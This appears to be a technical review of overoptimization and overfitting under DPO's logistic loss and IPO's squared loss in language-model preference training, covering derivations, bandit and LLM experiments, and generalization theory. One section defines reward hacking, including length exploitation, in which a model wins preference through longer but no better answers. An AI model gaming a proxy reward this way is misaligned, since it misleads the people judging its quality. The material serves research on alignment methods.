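# Overoptimization under squared-loss and logistic preference objectives: the experimental evidence

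## The two kinds of loss and the meaning of overoptimization

Preference optimization is a late stage in the training of a language model. The model has already learned to continue text from a large corpus and, in most cases, to imitate written examples of good answers through supervised fine-tuning. Developers then collect comparisons. An annotator, either a person or another model, reads a prompt with two responses and marks the better one. The prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response form a preference pair. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons are practical because people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

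The established way to use such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fit a separate reward model, which gives any response a numerical score, and then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. Since 2023 many have dropped the reward model and trained the language model directly on the pairs. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the best-known method of this kind, uses a logistic loss that keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and the rejected response widens. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) uses a squared loss with a finite target for the gap. Its designers proposed it to prevent overfitting, and later experiments on language models have tested how well it does so.

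### From preference pairs to the DPO loss

DPO rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of an annotator preferring y_w to y_l depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

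If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A difference of 2 gives the response with the higher reward about an 88% chance, and only an infinite difference makes the preference certain. Adding the same amount to every reward for a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so preference pairs carry information only about differences in reward.

In RLHF the reward enters an objective that also contains a penalty. Training maximizes

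E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model being trained, called the policy. The reference policy π_ref is a frozen copy of the model that training starts from, usually the supervised fine-tuned one. The KL divergence is the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over responses sampled from the trained model. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the trained model puts more probability on responses that are rare under the reference policy. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The regularization strength β sets how heavily each nat is penalized, so a small β lets the trained model move far from the reference policy.

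This problem has a known exact solution:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best policy is a reweighted reference policy, in which the weight of each response grows exponentially with its reward. Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. It runs over every possible response, which makes it impractical to compute. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, got round this obstacle by solving the equation for the reward:

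r(x, y) = β log[π_opt(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The first term on the right is the implicit reward: β times the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for the response. Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, so it drops out of the difference between two responses to the same prompt. What remains is β times the log-ratio margin ρ:

ρ = log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]

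DPO replaces the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry formula with βρ and maximizes the probability of the recorded preferences. The loss for a single pair is −log σ(βρ).

The margin measures change from the reference policy, a point that *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) develops at length. A model can therefore have a positive margin on a pair and still favour the rejected response. Suppose the reference policy gives the rejected response a log-probability 8 nats higher than the preferred one. A margin of 5 nats lowers the DPO loss for this pair but leaves the rejected response 3 nats ahead.

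### A push that fades and a push that reverses

The argument for a squared loss starts with unanimous annotators. If everyone prefers one response to another, only an infinite difference in reward satisfies the Bradley–Terry formula, and the optimal policy gives the rejected response zero probability whatever the value of β. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) argued that this can easily happen in practice. When a dataset has only a few labels for a comparison, they can all agree even if one annotator in five would have chosen differently. Two-stage RLHF has the same infinite optimum in theory, but its reward models underfit and don't reach it. Azar and colleagues regard this underfitting as implicit regularization, which DPO lost by removing the reward model.

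Their remedy changes what the policy maximizes. DPO in effect maximizes the log-odds of winning a comparison, which can run to infinity. IPO maximizes the probability of winning, which cannot exceed one, minus a KL penalty with coefficient τ. The resulting loss for a pair is

(ρ − 1/(2τ))²

The factor of one half arises because each pair enters the calculation twice, once in each order, with a target of 1/τ for the win and 0 for the loss. The two squares combine into one centred on the average of these targets, 1/(2τ). *REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) also uses a squared loss, (ρ/η − Δr)², where Δr is the difference between two reward-model scores, η is a step size, and ρ is measured relative to the previous round's model. Its target margin is therefore ηΔr, which varies from pair to pair.

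A training step widens the margin ρ when the slope of the loss with respect to ρ is negative. This slope is −βσ(−βρ) for DPO and 2(ρ − 1/(2τ)) for IPO.

| Margin ρ (nats) | Slope of DPO loss, β = 0.1 | Slope of IPO loss, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.050 | −10 |
| 5 | −0.038 | 0 |
| 10 | −0.027 | +10 |
| 50 | −0.0007 | +90 |

The signs of the slopes matter, but their sizes are not comparable between the two columns because common optimizers largely cancel the overall scale of a loss. DPO's slope stays negative at every margin and shrinks towards zero as the margin grows, while IPO's changes sign at 5 nats and then pulls the margin back more strongly the larger it gets.

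The losses are much harder to tell apart near the starting point, ρ = 0. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) expanded a family of such losses around that point and found that each behaves there like a squared loss. For DPO the expansion is log 2 − βρ/2 + β²ρ²/8, a parabola with its minimum at ρ = 2/β, or 20 nats at β = 0.1. The true DPO loss has no minimum, but the difference matters little for a run that ends with small margins, and no finite run reaches DPO's infinite optimum. Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as a partial remedy. Tang and colleagues add that real preferences are almost never deterministic, so the logistic loss behaves reasonably well in practice.

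### What the bound covers

Here, a bounded objective is a loss with a finite target margin. The loss value itself can be arbitrarily large, since (ρ − 1/(2τ))² grows without limit on either side of the target. Azar and colleagues use "bounded" to describe the function of the preference probability that the policy maximizes. *Suan* (2026), a paper on safety training, gives the usual short description of IPO, that it keeps the margin from growing without bound and so reduces overfitting.

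The tightness of the bound depends entirely on τ. At τ = 0.1 the target is 5 nats, meaning the odds of the preferred response against the rejected one are about 148 times what they were under the reference policy. At τ = 0.01 the target is 50 nats, a factor of roughly 5 × 10²¹. The bound therefore loosens as regularization weakens, which is when protection against a runaway margin would be most useful. Below the target, IPO widens the margin just as DPO does. A run at τ = 0.01 that stops with its margins around 20 nats never reaches the point where IPO starts to narrow the margin, which is the behavior that distinguishes it from DPO.

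The bound also applies only to a difference, so both responses can lose probability while ρ is exactly on target, and it holds only on the training pairs. In the earlier example, the reference policy favored the rejected response by 8 nats. A target of 5 nats would leave that pair in the wrong order, whereas DPO would keep increasing ρ, though with an ever weaker gradient.

A reported β for IPO can be interpreted only if one knows which formula it belongs to, because papers write the loss in different ways. Tang and colleagues use (βρ − 1)², as do Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. This expression equals β²(ρ − 1/β)², which is the original IPO loss with β = 2τ, multiplied by β². Its target is 1/β, so β = 0.1 means a target of 10 nats, whereas τ = 0.1 in the original loss means 5. *Direct Preference Optimization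 with Rating Information* (2026) keeps the original form but writes β for τ, so β = 0.1 there means a target of 5 nats.

### Overoptimization with a reward model and without one

The term overoptimization comes from research on reward models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) starts from Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A reward model is an imperfect substitute for human judgement, and a policy that optimizes it too hard gives worse answers. Measuring this effect with human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers built a synthetic setup in which a reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the human annotators and its scores, the gold reward, counted as the truth. They trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 comparisons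 labelled by the gold model, and then optimized a language model against a proxy. The proxy's score kept climbing, while the gold score first rose and later fell. The proxies are deliberately smaller than the gold model. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), this imitates the fact that human preferences are too complex for a network of limited capacity to capture.

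Overoptimization is the part of training in which the measure being optimized still improves while quality by an independent measure stalls or falls. Usage varies a little on whether a stall is enough. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, at one point require the true reward to fall, but elsewhere write that performance "can plateau or degrade".

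Two further results from the original experiments bear on the comparison of DPO with IPO. Gao, Schulman and Hilton plotted the gold score against the KL divergence from the initial model, as most later studies do, but they warned against using KL to compare different methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Models trained with different losses may therefore reach the same KL without having exploited their data to the same degree. They also found that a KL penalty made the gold score level off sooner without improving it at any given KL, much as early stopping would, although they suspected that this finding was sensitive to their hyperparameters. IPO's finite target margin might also do no more than early stopping does. Producing a better model at the same distance from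 the reference policy would be a larger achievement, because early stopping cannot do that.

Direct methods train no reward model, so the implicit reward is usually taken as the proxy instead. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) treat it this way in *Reward Bias Substitution*, and *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the failure of direct methods as overoptimization of it. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) pursue the same parallel but concede that reward hacking is "not well-defined" for these methods. The algebra above suggests why. In the experiments with a gold reward, the proxy stays fixed while the policy changes. The implicit reward, however, is a function of the policy, and every policy is already the exact optimum for its own implicit reward. Optimization pressure comes only from fitting the preference pairs, so the measure that improves is the training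 loss. Under DPO, a lower loss on a pair always goes with a wider margin. Under IPO, this holds only up to the target margin, beyond which a wider margin raises the loss.

The implicit reward cannot be used to check itself, so researchers use a separate judge. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers the trained model's response to a fixed opponent's. Rafailov and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare their models' summaries of Reddit posts with the summaries in the dataset, and used the win rate in place of the older experiments' gold reward. They found that a training measure, the implicit reward's accuracy at ranking pairs, was a poor guide to the win rate. For DPO, the two had little or no relation. For IPO, there was a weak positive relation, but it disappeared among models of the same size. Tang and colleagues stayed closer to the original design by training a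 preference model with 11 billion parameters as their judge.

A win rate is still a proxy, since a judge that favours long answers will reward padding. More generally, Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of prompts and responses, including a win rate, can show whether a correction has removed a bias or only shifted the optimization pressure onto another one. This objection applies only partly to win rates computed on fresh answers from the trained model, but each is still a single number that does not show which feature of the answers has changed.

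### Overfitting, overoptimization and reward hacking

A model overfits when it keeps improving on its training pairs without improving on new pairs from the same source, for instance because it has treated a label that arose by chance as certain. IPO's designers meant to address this problem. Overoptimization concerns the answers the model writes, and it can occur before the model sees any data twice. In the 2024 experiments, weakly regularized runs reached their best win rate about a quarter of the way through the first pass over the dataset. Preventing overfitting may therefore leave much of the overoptimization in place.

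Many authors, including Aouad and colleagues, use "reward hacking" as another name for overoptimization. Formal definitions are stricter, and they disagree. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) defines it as occurring when optimizing an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. The paper calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward, and proves that, across all stochastic policies, this holds only when one of the two rewards is constant. By that standard, practically every proxy is hackable. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead counts a policy as reward hacking when its true reward falls below that of the base policy. A model whose quality rises and then falls, but stays above its starting level, has overoptimized but is not reward hacking by this definition.

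For comparing losses, it is more informative to define reward hacking narrowly, as a model gaining on the proxy through an identifiable feature other than quality. The most familiar example is length exploitation, in which a model wins preference by writing longer responses that are no better. A falling win rate does not establish this kind of reward hacking, since a model can also get worse by moving probability onto odd responses that no annotator saw. Reward hacking can also occur while the win rate holds steady, if the judge favors the same feature as the proxy.

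## Overfitting to the training pairs

IPO sets a finite target for the margin between the preferred and rejected responses because a handful of labels can make a preference look certain, and DPO's logistic loss then pushes the optimal margin to infinity. This holds for a model that can set the probability of every response freely and that trains until the loss stops falling. Developers usually stop training language models long before that point, and the margins measured after one pass over the data are so small that the infinite optimum is a poor guide to a typical run. DPO still memorizes some of its training labels in that one pass.

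### From single labels to infinite margins

Azar and colleagues' argument starts with the data. Most preference datasets hold one annotator's judgment for each pair or release only the majority's choice, as Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) note in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. If 80% of annotators would choose y1 over y2, a dataset with one label per pair records the preference as either 100% or 0%. Extra labels help only slowly. With three annotators, the recorded preference would still be 100% about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

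With two responses, a reference policy that gives them equal probability, and β = τ = 0.1, the DPO and IPO losses are minimized at different margins. If there are enough labels to reveal the true preference of 0.8 for y1, the DPO loss is smallest where σ(βρ) = 0.8, which gives ρ = log 4 / 0.1, or 13.9 nats. The IPO optimum is the average of its targets, which are +5 for 80% of the labels and −5 for the other 20%, so it is 3. If every observed label favors y1, no finite margin satisfies σ(βρ) = 1, so the DPO optimum is infinite, while the IPO optimum is 5.

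| Regularization strength and labels | DPO: optimal margin | DPO: probability of y1 | IPO: optimal margin | IPO: probability of y1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, labels show 80% | 13.9 | 0.999999 | 3 | 0.95 |
| 0.1, all labels agree | infinite | 1 | 5 | 0.993 |
| 1, labels show 80% | 1.4 | 0.80 | 0.3 | 0.57 |
| 1, all labels agree | infinite | 1 | 0.5 | 0.62 |

At a regularization strength of 0.1, misleadingly unanimous preferences hardly change the DPO policy, which would give y2 a probability of only about one in a million anyway. The damage is much clearer at a strength of 1, where the probability of y1 should be 0.80 but goes to 1, so the policy isn't strongly regularized even when the developer chooses a high strength.

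When the labels agree, IPO's optimal policy in this two-response case is π(y1) = σ(0.5/τ). The 0.5 is the difference between the two responses' win rates against an opponent drawn at random from the pair. y1 wins three quarters of the time and y2 one quarter, counting a response's comparison with itself as half a win. Under IPO, π(y1) is 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.993 at τ = 0.1, and it approaches the reference policy's 0.5 as τ grows. Under DPO, π(y1) is 1 for every τ.

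A drawback of IPO's finite target is that, with one label per pair, it is the same 5 nats whether 99% of people prefer the chosen response or only 55% do. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (Rho, 2025) describes this as a uniform target of one half for the margin times the regularization strength. In the Bradley–Terry model, a reward difference of one half corresponds to a 62% preference, so IPO exaggerates weaker preferences and understates stronger ones. The target also doesn't correct wrong labels. In the example, a single annotator has a one-in-five chance of choosing y2, and both losses then widen the margin in the wrong direction, IPO by 5 nats and DPO without limit.

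### The bandit experiments

Azar and colleagues tested the argument on bandit problems, in which a policy chooses among a few actions without a prompt. Their first experiment had three actions and three recorded preferences: y_a over y_b, y_b over y_c, and y_a over y_c. The policy was a softmax over three adjustable numbers. They trained it for 18,000 steps with the Adam optimizer, using a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of nine preferences drawn with replacement. They tried several values of τ, the regularization strength in both losses, and repeated each setting with 10 random seeds. The curves were almost identical across seeds.

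DPO put all its probability on y_a at every τ. IPO stayed close to the reference policy when regularization was strong and became greedier as τ fell. Solving the IPO problem directly for a uniform reference gives an optimal probability for y_a of 0.45 at τ = 1 and 0.96 at τ = 0.1. IPO cannot match the target margin for all three pairs, because the margin between y_a and y_c is the sum of the other two. At τ = 0.1 the target is 5 nats for every pair, but the optimal margin is 6.7 nats between y_a and y_c and 3.3 for each of the other two pairs.

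A second experiment included an action, y_c, that never wins. DPO drove its probability to zero at every value of τ, while IPO lowered it by an amount that depended on τ. Azar and colleagues consider this case much more common in real data, since a small dataset drawn from a huge space of responses will contain many that never win. The dataset printed in the paper cannot have produced this result, because it lists only y_a over y_b and y_b over y_a. With y_c in no pair, neither loss would change its parameter. The actual run presumably included a pair that y_c lost.

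The last experiment used four actions with partly circular preferences. Action y1 beats y2 with probability 0.99, y2 beats y3 with probability 0.75, and y3 beats y1 with probability 0.75. Action y4 beats each of the others with probability 0.75. At τ = 0.1, IPO chose y4 and DPO chose y1, which the paper attributes to the 0.99 preference. But at the minimum of the logistic loss, each action's predicted number of wins equals its observed number. If all pairs occur equally often, DPO therefore ranks the actions by their average chance of winning, like IPO. That average is 0.69 for y4 and 0.50 for y1, so DPO's choice of y1 must have had some further cause, perhaps an uneven sample of comparisons.

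Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, ran a similar three-action problem with preferences generated from underlying probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At a regularization strength of 10⁻⁵, DPO and IPO both converged to choosing only the best action. This is expected for IPO because its target at this strength is 50,000 nats. Both sets of experiments confirm the formulas' predictions about optima, but they don't show how close a language model gets to an optimum.

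### Why language models stop short of the optimum

The first difference is how many times the model trains on each pair. Over 18,000 steps with batches of nine, the bandit policy trained on each of its three preferences about 54,000 times. A language model trained for one epoch, a single pass over the dataset, trains on each pair once, so it cannot have fitted a pair's label before that step.

Unanimous labels produce an infinite optimum only if the model can satisfy all of them at once. Azar and colleagues mention, but do not pursue, a dataset in which y_a beats y_b, y_b beats y_c and y_c beats y_a. Every pair again has one unanimous label, but the pairs share parameters, so widening one margin must narrow another, and the DPO optimum is the uniform policy with all margins at zero. A large language model may well satisfy all its labels over many epochs, since most responses occur in only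 one pair. In a single epoch, what it learns from one pair also changes its behavior on similar pairs, and conflicting labels partly cancel.

Noisy labels can keep the DPO optimum finite. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites estimates that more than 25% of the labels are wrong in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of conversations judged for helpfulness and harmlessness. Suppose that people agree unanimously on every pair and that random errors flip a quarter of the labels. If the model cannot tell which labels are wrong, the apparent preference probability is 0.75. At a regularization strength of 0.1, the optimal margin is then 11 nats for DPO and 2.5 for IPO. The DPO optimum becomes infinite again only if the model memorizes individual labels, in which case a quarter of its margins grow in the wrong direction.

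DPO's gradient also limits the margins, because it shrinks as they grow. At β = 0.1, a pair's weight σ(−βρ) drops from 0.5 at the start of training to 0.007 at a margin of 50 nats, so a pair with that margin barely influences the next update, particularly when the batch contains fresh pairs. Adam weakened this effect in the bandit experiments, because it rescales each step by the recent size of the gradient and the gradients of all three pairs shrank together. A smaller β also weakens the effect. At β = 0.01, the weight is still 0.38 at 50 nats.

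Hu and colleagues accept that DPO's optimum ignores the reference policy when each pair has one label, but they attribute DPO's better behavior in practice to implicit constraints such as early stopping, weight decay and the limited number of updates in one epoch. These constraints also break the derivation of DPO, which assumes, as IPO's does, that the policy can take any form. In a bandit test, the researchers added the same weight penalty to DPO and to RLHF with the correct reward. The two methods gave nearly identical policies without the penalty and increasingly different ones as it grew. Early stopping may therefore prevent margins from growing without limit, but the resulting policy is no longer the one that β is supposed to select.

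### Margins and rankings after training

In *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained three models of about 3 billion parameters on HH-RLHF, using a standard DPO setup with one epoch and β = 0.1. They report the average of βρ on held-out pairs. Dividing this by β gives the average margin in nats.

| Model | Mean held-out margin (nats) | Held-out pairs with a positive margin | Held-out DPO loss |
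|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 3.1 | 62.5% | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 3.9 | 64.8% | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.9 | 66.2% | 0.60 |

On average, then, DPO did not reach the 5 nats that IPO would target at τ = 0.1. The margins vary widely, and more than a third are zero or negative. If all of Qwen's margins had been 3.9 nats, its loss would have been 0.52 instead of 0.62. Some pairs may well have gone far past 5 nats, and IPO would have limited those margins. Margins on the training pairs could also be larger than these.

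Jiang and colleagues also compared training pairs with held-out pairs by simulating an attacker who guesses which response the annotator preferred from the model's scores for the two. With standard DPO, training improved the guesses more on training pairs than on held-out pairs, by 9.8 percentage points on HH-RLHF, 7.4 on Reddit summaries and 9.6 on UltraFeedback, a dataset of instruction-following conversations. One epoch is evidently enough for the model to memorize some labels. The DPO loss may not cause all of this memorization, because the standard recipe starts with supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, which already makes the model favor them.

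The same experiments suggest that this memorization did little to improve performance on new pairs. The researchers' own variant randomly rescales the loss to hide the labels and replaces the first stage with fine-tuning on both responses equally. Its extra gain stayed below one point on all three datasets in the main test. With a somewhat looser privacy setting, the gain remained near zero, yet the variant still gave 63.6% of held-out pairs a positive margin on Qwen, compared with 64.8% for standard DPO.

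Longer training produces overfitting in the ordinary sense. In 2024, Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF with DPO. They followed Pythia for five epochs, and its training loss kept falling after the loss on validation pairs had begun to rise. They also tracked ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the trained model gives the preferred response the higher probability, regardless of the reference policy's probabilities. When the validation loss was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs that the reference policy ranked wrongly. It had mostly widened the margins of pairs that were already in the right order, and ranking accuracy rose substantially only well after overfitting began.

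The size of the reference policy's errors explains this. If the reference policy favors the rejected response by c nats, DPO corrects the ranking only once the loss on that pair falls to −log σ(βc). For an error of 8 nats at β = 0.1, this threshold is 0.37, which is below both the starting loss of 0.69 and the held-out averages of 0.60 to 0.63 in the table above.

Chen and colleagues also tested finished chat models, including Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B IT and two models trained with DPO. On one validation set, these four ranked 40% to 42% of pairs correctly, or 53% to 54% after adjusting for length. Raw accuracy can fall below 50% because the preferred response is often longer, and longer texts have lower total probabilities. If the models had been perfectly optimized on the true share of annotators preferring each response, their median accuracy without the length adjustment would have been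 93% to 99%, depending on the model. As Chen and colleagues stress, ranking accuracy is a poor measure of quality, but a gap this wide makes it hard to believe that the models came close to the optimum of their objective.

Overfitting may also be uneven across pairs. *DA-DPO* (2026) tracked the implicit rewards of LLaVA-v1.5-7B, an image-and-text model, after training on 90% of a preference dataset and holding out the other 10%. It grouped the held-out pairs by difficulty and concluded that standard DPO over-optimizes the easier ones. IPO's target should restrain exactly these pairs, but the paper instead weights pairs by difficulty. Rho also adjusts the signal for each pair, on the grounds that a uniform target may hold back informative pairs as well as obvious ones.

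### Does a separate reward model prevent memorization?

Azar and colleagues attribute the robustness of two-stage RLHF to its underfitted reward model, whose finite scores the KL penalty can balance. If the reward model's scores for two responses differ by 2, the optimal margin is 2/β, which is 20 nats at β = 0.1 and 2 nats at β = 1.

This explanation doesn't fully settle the question, because DPO's implicit reward underfits too. Its held-out reward differences after one epoch are 0.3 to 0.5, far from infinite. A separate reward model may still help in another way, because the policy never trains on the annotated responses during the reinforcement learning stage, and they affect it only through a score.

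*Exposing Privacy Gaps* (Feng, Kasa and colleagues, 2024) compared DPO with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. On two datasets, they found it easier to tell from a DPO model's outputs than from a PPO model's whether a given example had been in the preference data. Their theoretical argument that DPO overfits more is weaker, because it compares upper bounds on the two methods' errors, which need not be close to the errors themselves, and sets β to zero, which removes the regularization at issue.

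IPO's finite target does not seem to restore all the protection that a separate reward model provides. In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) prompted models with the beginning of a training example and checked whether they reproduced the rest almost exactly. They discounted completions that a control model not trained on the example could also produce. RLHF models rarely reproduced the reward model's training data, whereas models trained directly with IPO were more likely to reproduce their preference data. The IPO tests used Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion parameters and did not include a comparison with DPO, so the finite target may still have reduced memorization relative to a logistic loss. Reproducing a text is also a different failure from fitting its preference label too closely.

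### Generalization theory for finite training

Newer theory has moved from the infinite optimum to what a model can learn from limited data. Im and Li analyze a family of losses that includes DPO, IPO and the hinge loss over a limited number of gradient steps, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. They assume that the model's internal representations of the two kinds of example cluster around two directions. If the clusters are tight and far enough apart, the chance of a wrong-signed margin on a new pair stays close to zero as long as the share of flipped labels is far enough below one half, because correct labels on similar examples then outweigh the wrong ones. The required gap below one half shrinks roughly as √(log N / N), where N is the number of training pairs.

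Their experiments fit this account. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B for two epochs on Anthropic's datasets of statements about model behavior, flipping between 0% and 50% of the labels and averaging over 10 runs. Under all three losses, as more labels were flipped, accuracy held up longer for a behavior whose examples the model separated clearly than for one whose examples lay close together. Separability thus explained robustness without reference to a finite target. However, the test is limited as a comparison of DPO with IPO, because accuracy depends only on the sign of a margin and the case for IPO concerns its size.

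In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) study how accurately DPO predicts preferences from changes relative to the reference policy. They show that this accuracy falls short of the best possible by at most √2 times the square root of the excess logistic loss. The bound is loose, since an excess loss of 0.01 still allows a shortfall of 14 percentage points. They also identify an error that neither more data nor a larger model can remove. DPO's margins come from differences between scores, so the reward differences around any three responses must sum to zero. Circular preferences, like those in the four-action bandit, violate this condition. IPO has the same restriction because its margins come from the same kind of difference.

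Their results for finite datasets apply when scores are clipped to a fixed range and true preferences are never completely certain. Both conditions exclude the case that motivated IPO. Clipping limits the scores directly and keeps the logistic loss, so a squared loss is not needed just to keep the margin finite.

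## How strongly each loss holds the model near its starting point

Real training stops early enough to keep margins finite under either loss. The regularization strength β is meant to determine how far the model moves before then, but the same β keeps a model closer to its starting point under a squared loss than under a logistic one. Both losses constrain the model only on the responses in the dataset. In a controlled comparison, Tang and colleagues found that the two losses reached similar peak win rates at a similar KL divergence, though at different values of β. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, found the squared loss far more stable over a long run, but their logistic run was much more weakly regularized.

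### One family of losses

Tang and colleagues start from the observation that fitting a reward model is a binary classification problem. The model classifies a pair correctly when it gives the preferred response the higher score. Counting errors gives a loss that is hard to minimize, so statisticians usually minimize a convex function f of the score difference instead. Replacing the score difference with βρ turns any such f into a loss for training a language model directly:

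E[f(βρ)]

The average runs over the preference pairs in the dataset. Tang and colleagues call this family generalized preference optimization (GPO). DPO uses the logistic function and IPO the squared function, here with a target margin of 1/β. SLiC, another direct method, uses the hinge function, which falls linearly until βρ = 1 and is zero from there on. Three more functions from the classification literature give losses that no existing preference method used. Every f in the family must slope downward at zero, so that training begins by widening the margin.

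For small βρ, a Taylor expansion splits the loss into three terms:

E[f(βρ)] ≈ f(0) + f′(0)·β·E[ρ] + ½·f″(0)·β²·E[ρ²]

The first term is constant. The second optimizes for preference, since f′(0) is negative and the loss falls as the average margin grows. The third penalizes margins of either sign and is zero only when the model keeps the reference policy's relative probabilities for every pair. Completing the square shows that the sum is equivalent to a squared loss with β multiplied by |f″(0)/f′(0)|, so this ratio measures how strong the penalty is relative to the preference term.

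For DPO's logistic loss, f(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)), the first derivative at zero is −1/2 and the second is 1/4, so the second is half the size of the first. For IPO's squared loss, f(z) = (z − 1)², the derivatives at zero are −2 and 2, which are equal in size. Near the starting point, DPO therefore needs twice IPO's β for the same relative penalty.

| Loss | f(z), with z = βρ | f′(0) | f″(0) | Ratio | Slope at large margins |
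|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | log(1 + e^(−z)) | −1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | negative, fading |
| Squared (IPO) | (z − 1)² | −2 | 2 | 1 | positive |
| Hinge (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − z) | −1 | 0 | 0 | zero |
| Exponential | e^(−z) | −1 | 1 | 1 | negative, fading |
| Truncated squared | max(0, 1 − z)² | −2 | 2 | 1 | zero |
| Savage | 1/(1 + e^z)² | −1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 | negative, fading |

The Savage loss is convex only for βρ above −0.69. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) defines a wider family of losses that need only be quasi-convex, meaning that they never rise and then fall again. The paper argues that all losses in this family, including DPO and IPO, share certain limitations.

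For every loss except the squared loss, the expansion holds only near the starting point, so behavior at large margins (last column of the table) also matters. Tang and colleagues reran Azar and colleagues' three-action bandit at β = 1. The exponential and Savage losses put all the probability on the winning action, as DPO does, while the hinge and truncated squared losses kept the policy closer to the reference, as IPO does.

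If a share p of the labels favors one response, DPO's logistic loss is smallest when the margin ρ satisfies βρ = log(p/(1 − p)), and IPO's squared loss is smallest when βρ = 2p − 1. The DPO value is about twice the IPO value when the labels are nearly evenly split, 2.3 times at p = 0.8 and 4.7 times at p = 0.99. DPO therefore needs a β at least twice as large as IPO's to have the same optimal margin, and much larger when the labels are almost unanimous.

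### Why the penalty is not a KL penalty

RLHF penalizes the KL divergence, which averages over responses sampled from the model being trained. The penalty in the expansion, ½E[ρ²] apart from its coefficient, averages over the responses in the dataset, so a model can change a great deal without changing the penalty. Suppose the dataset compares only responses A and B, and the reference policy gives each of them a probability of 49.5% and a third response, C, 1%. If training moves these probabilities to 25%, 25% and 50%, the margin between A and B and the penalty both stay at zero, but the KL divergence rises to 1.6 nats.

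The two are nevertheless closely related. The gradient of the KL divergence is the average, over the model's own responses, of log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] · ∇log π(y). Now take two independent responses from the model, let ρ be the difference between their log-ratios, and differentiate ρ² while holding the sampled responses fixed. The result contains four products. The two that mix the responses average to zero, because ∇log π(y) averages to zero over the model's own samples. Each of the other two is proportional to the KL gradient. This gives

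∇KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[∇(¼ρ²)], with both responses drawn from π

Tang and colleagues print ½ instead of ¼, an error that affects only the scale. Tang and Munos (2025) give a one-response version in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*. They show that differentiating half the squared log-ratio of a response sampled from the model gives the KL gradient on average, even though half the squared log-ratio is a biased estimate of the KL divergence itself. Differentiating the plain log-ratio, which is an unbiased estimate, gives zero on average. A squared penalty is therefore a sound way to control KL if the responses come from the current model, but DPO and IPO apply it to a fixed dataset.

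Tang and colleagues built a one-dimensional example of how this can go wrong. The reference policy is a mixture of three Gaussians centered at −0.8, 0 and 0.8. The trained policy is the same mixture shifted by an adjustable amount c, and the dataset is drawn from three narrower Gaussians with randomly placed centers. Both the KL divergence and the penalty are zero at c = 0, but the penalty also has local minima far from zero, where gradient descent on the penalty could settle while the KL divergence stayed large. They found such a case within five random draws. However, fine-tuning starts at the reference policy, where the two quantities agree, so the example mainly concerns a model that has already drifted away.

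Tang and colleagues also measured the penalty and the KL divergence while training language models to summarize text with the squared loss. At large β, the penalty stayed small and the KL divergence rose and fell with it. At small β, the penalty grew quickly and the two were much less correlated. In the region where they were well correlated, the penalty ranged from about 0.03 to 3 and the KL divergence from about 0.3 to 30 nats, so KL was about ten times as large as the penalty. Tang and colleagues describe the variation in KL as an order of magnitude more drastic, but both ranges span a factor of 100. At the top of the range, a typical margin of only 2.5 nats on the dataset corresponded to a KL divergence of about 30 nats. If the dataset's responses had come from the model itself, KL would have been roughly half the penalty for small changes. The other losses behaved similarly, though KL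 varied slightly more under the logistic loss.

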